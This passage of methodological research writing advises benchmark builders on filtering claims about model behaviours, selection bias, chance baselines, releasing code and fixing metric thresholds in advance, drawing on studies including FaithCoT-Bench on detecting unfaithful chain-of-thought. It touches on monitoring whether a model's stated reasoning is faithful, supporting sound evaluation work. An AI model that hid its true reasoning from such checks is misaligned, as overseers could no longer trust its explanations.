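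The builder should also say what share of the pool each rule discarded. Karvonen and colleagues' filters kept 29 per cent of the claims about Gemma-3-27B, 37 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 27 per cent for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They found that more capable models show fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. Even with the same filters, two models' scores on such sets therefore come from differently selected cases.

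Some selection happens before any filter runs. Karvonen and colleagues investigated behaviours that occurred in at least 30 per cent of responses, but a claim counts as true only if an edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points. Eliminating a behaviour that occurs 40 per cent of the time changes its rate by only 40 points. Behaviours that occur less than half the time can therefore supply true claims only through edits that make them much more common, so the final set probably under-represents their causes.

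Every score needs a baseline computed on the same cases. Angdembay and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, whose chance level equals the share of unfaithful chains. Reversed step removal scores well above chance on right answers (0.367 against 0.204) and close to chance on wrong ones (0.565 against 0.544), even though its raw score is higher on wrong answers. For explanation pairs, the scorer given only the text is usually a more demanding baseline than chance.

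Releasing the unfiltered pool lets others check how much the selection affected the results, as it did in one of Karvonen and colleagues' comparisons. The release should include a version number and the code that computes every score. FaithCoT-Bench's release contains the step-removal scores but not the module that produced them. When Angdembay and colleagues rewrote the metric from its description, their scores for 30 chains correlated at only 0.71 with the stored ones.

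The builder should fix the threshold and the direction of each metric before scoring any of them. Someone who has already seen the results for metrics A and B can make either one win by moving the threshold. Angdembay and colleagues disclose that they reversed step removal after seeing it score below 0.5, but a metric that researchers may always reverse can never do worse than chance. They were stricter with the judge, writing a single prompt before seeing any of its output and never changing it. If a builder later finds a good reason to move the threshold, publishing the results at both thresholds shows whether the change affected the ranking.
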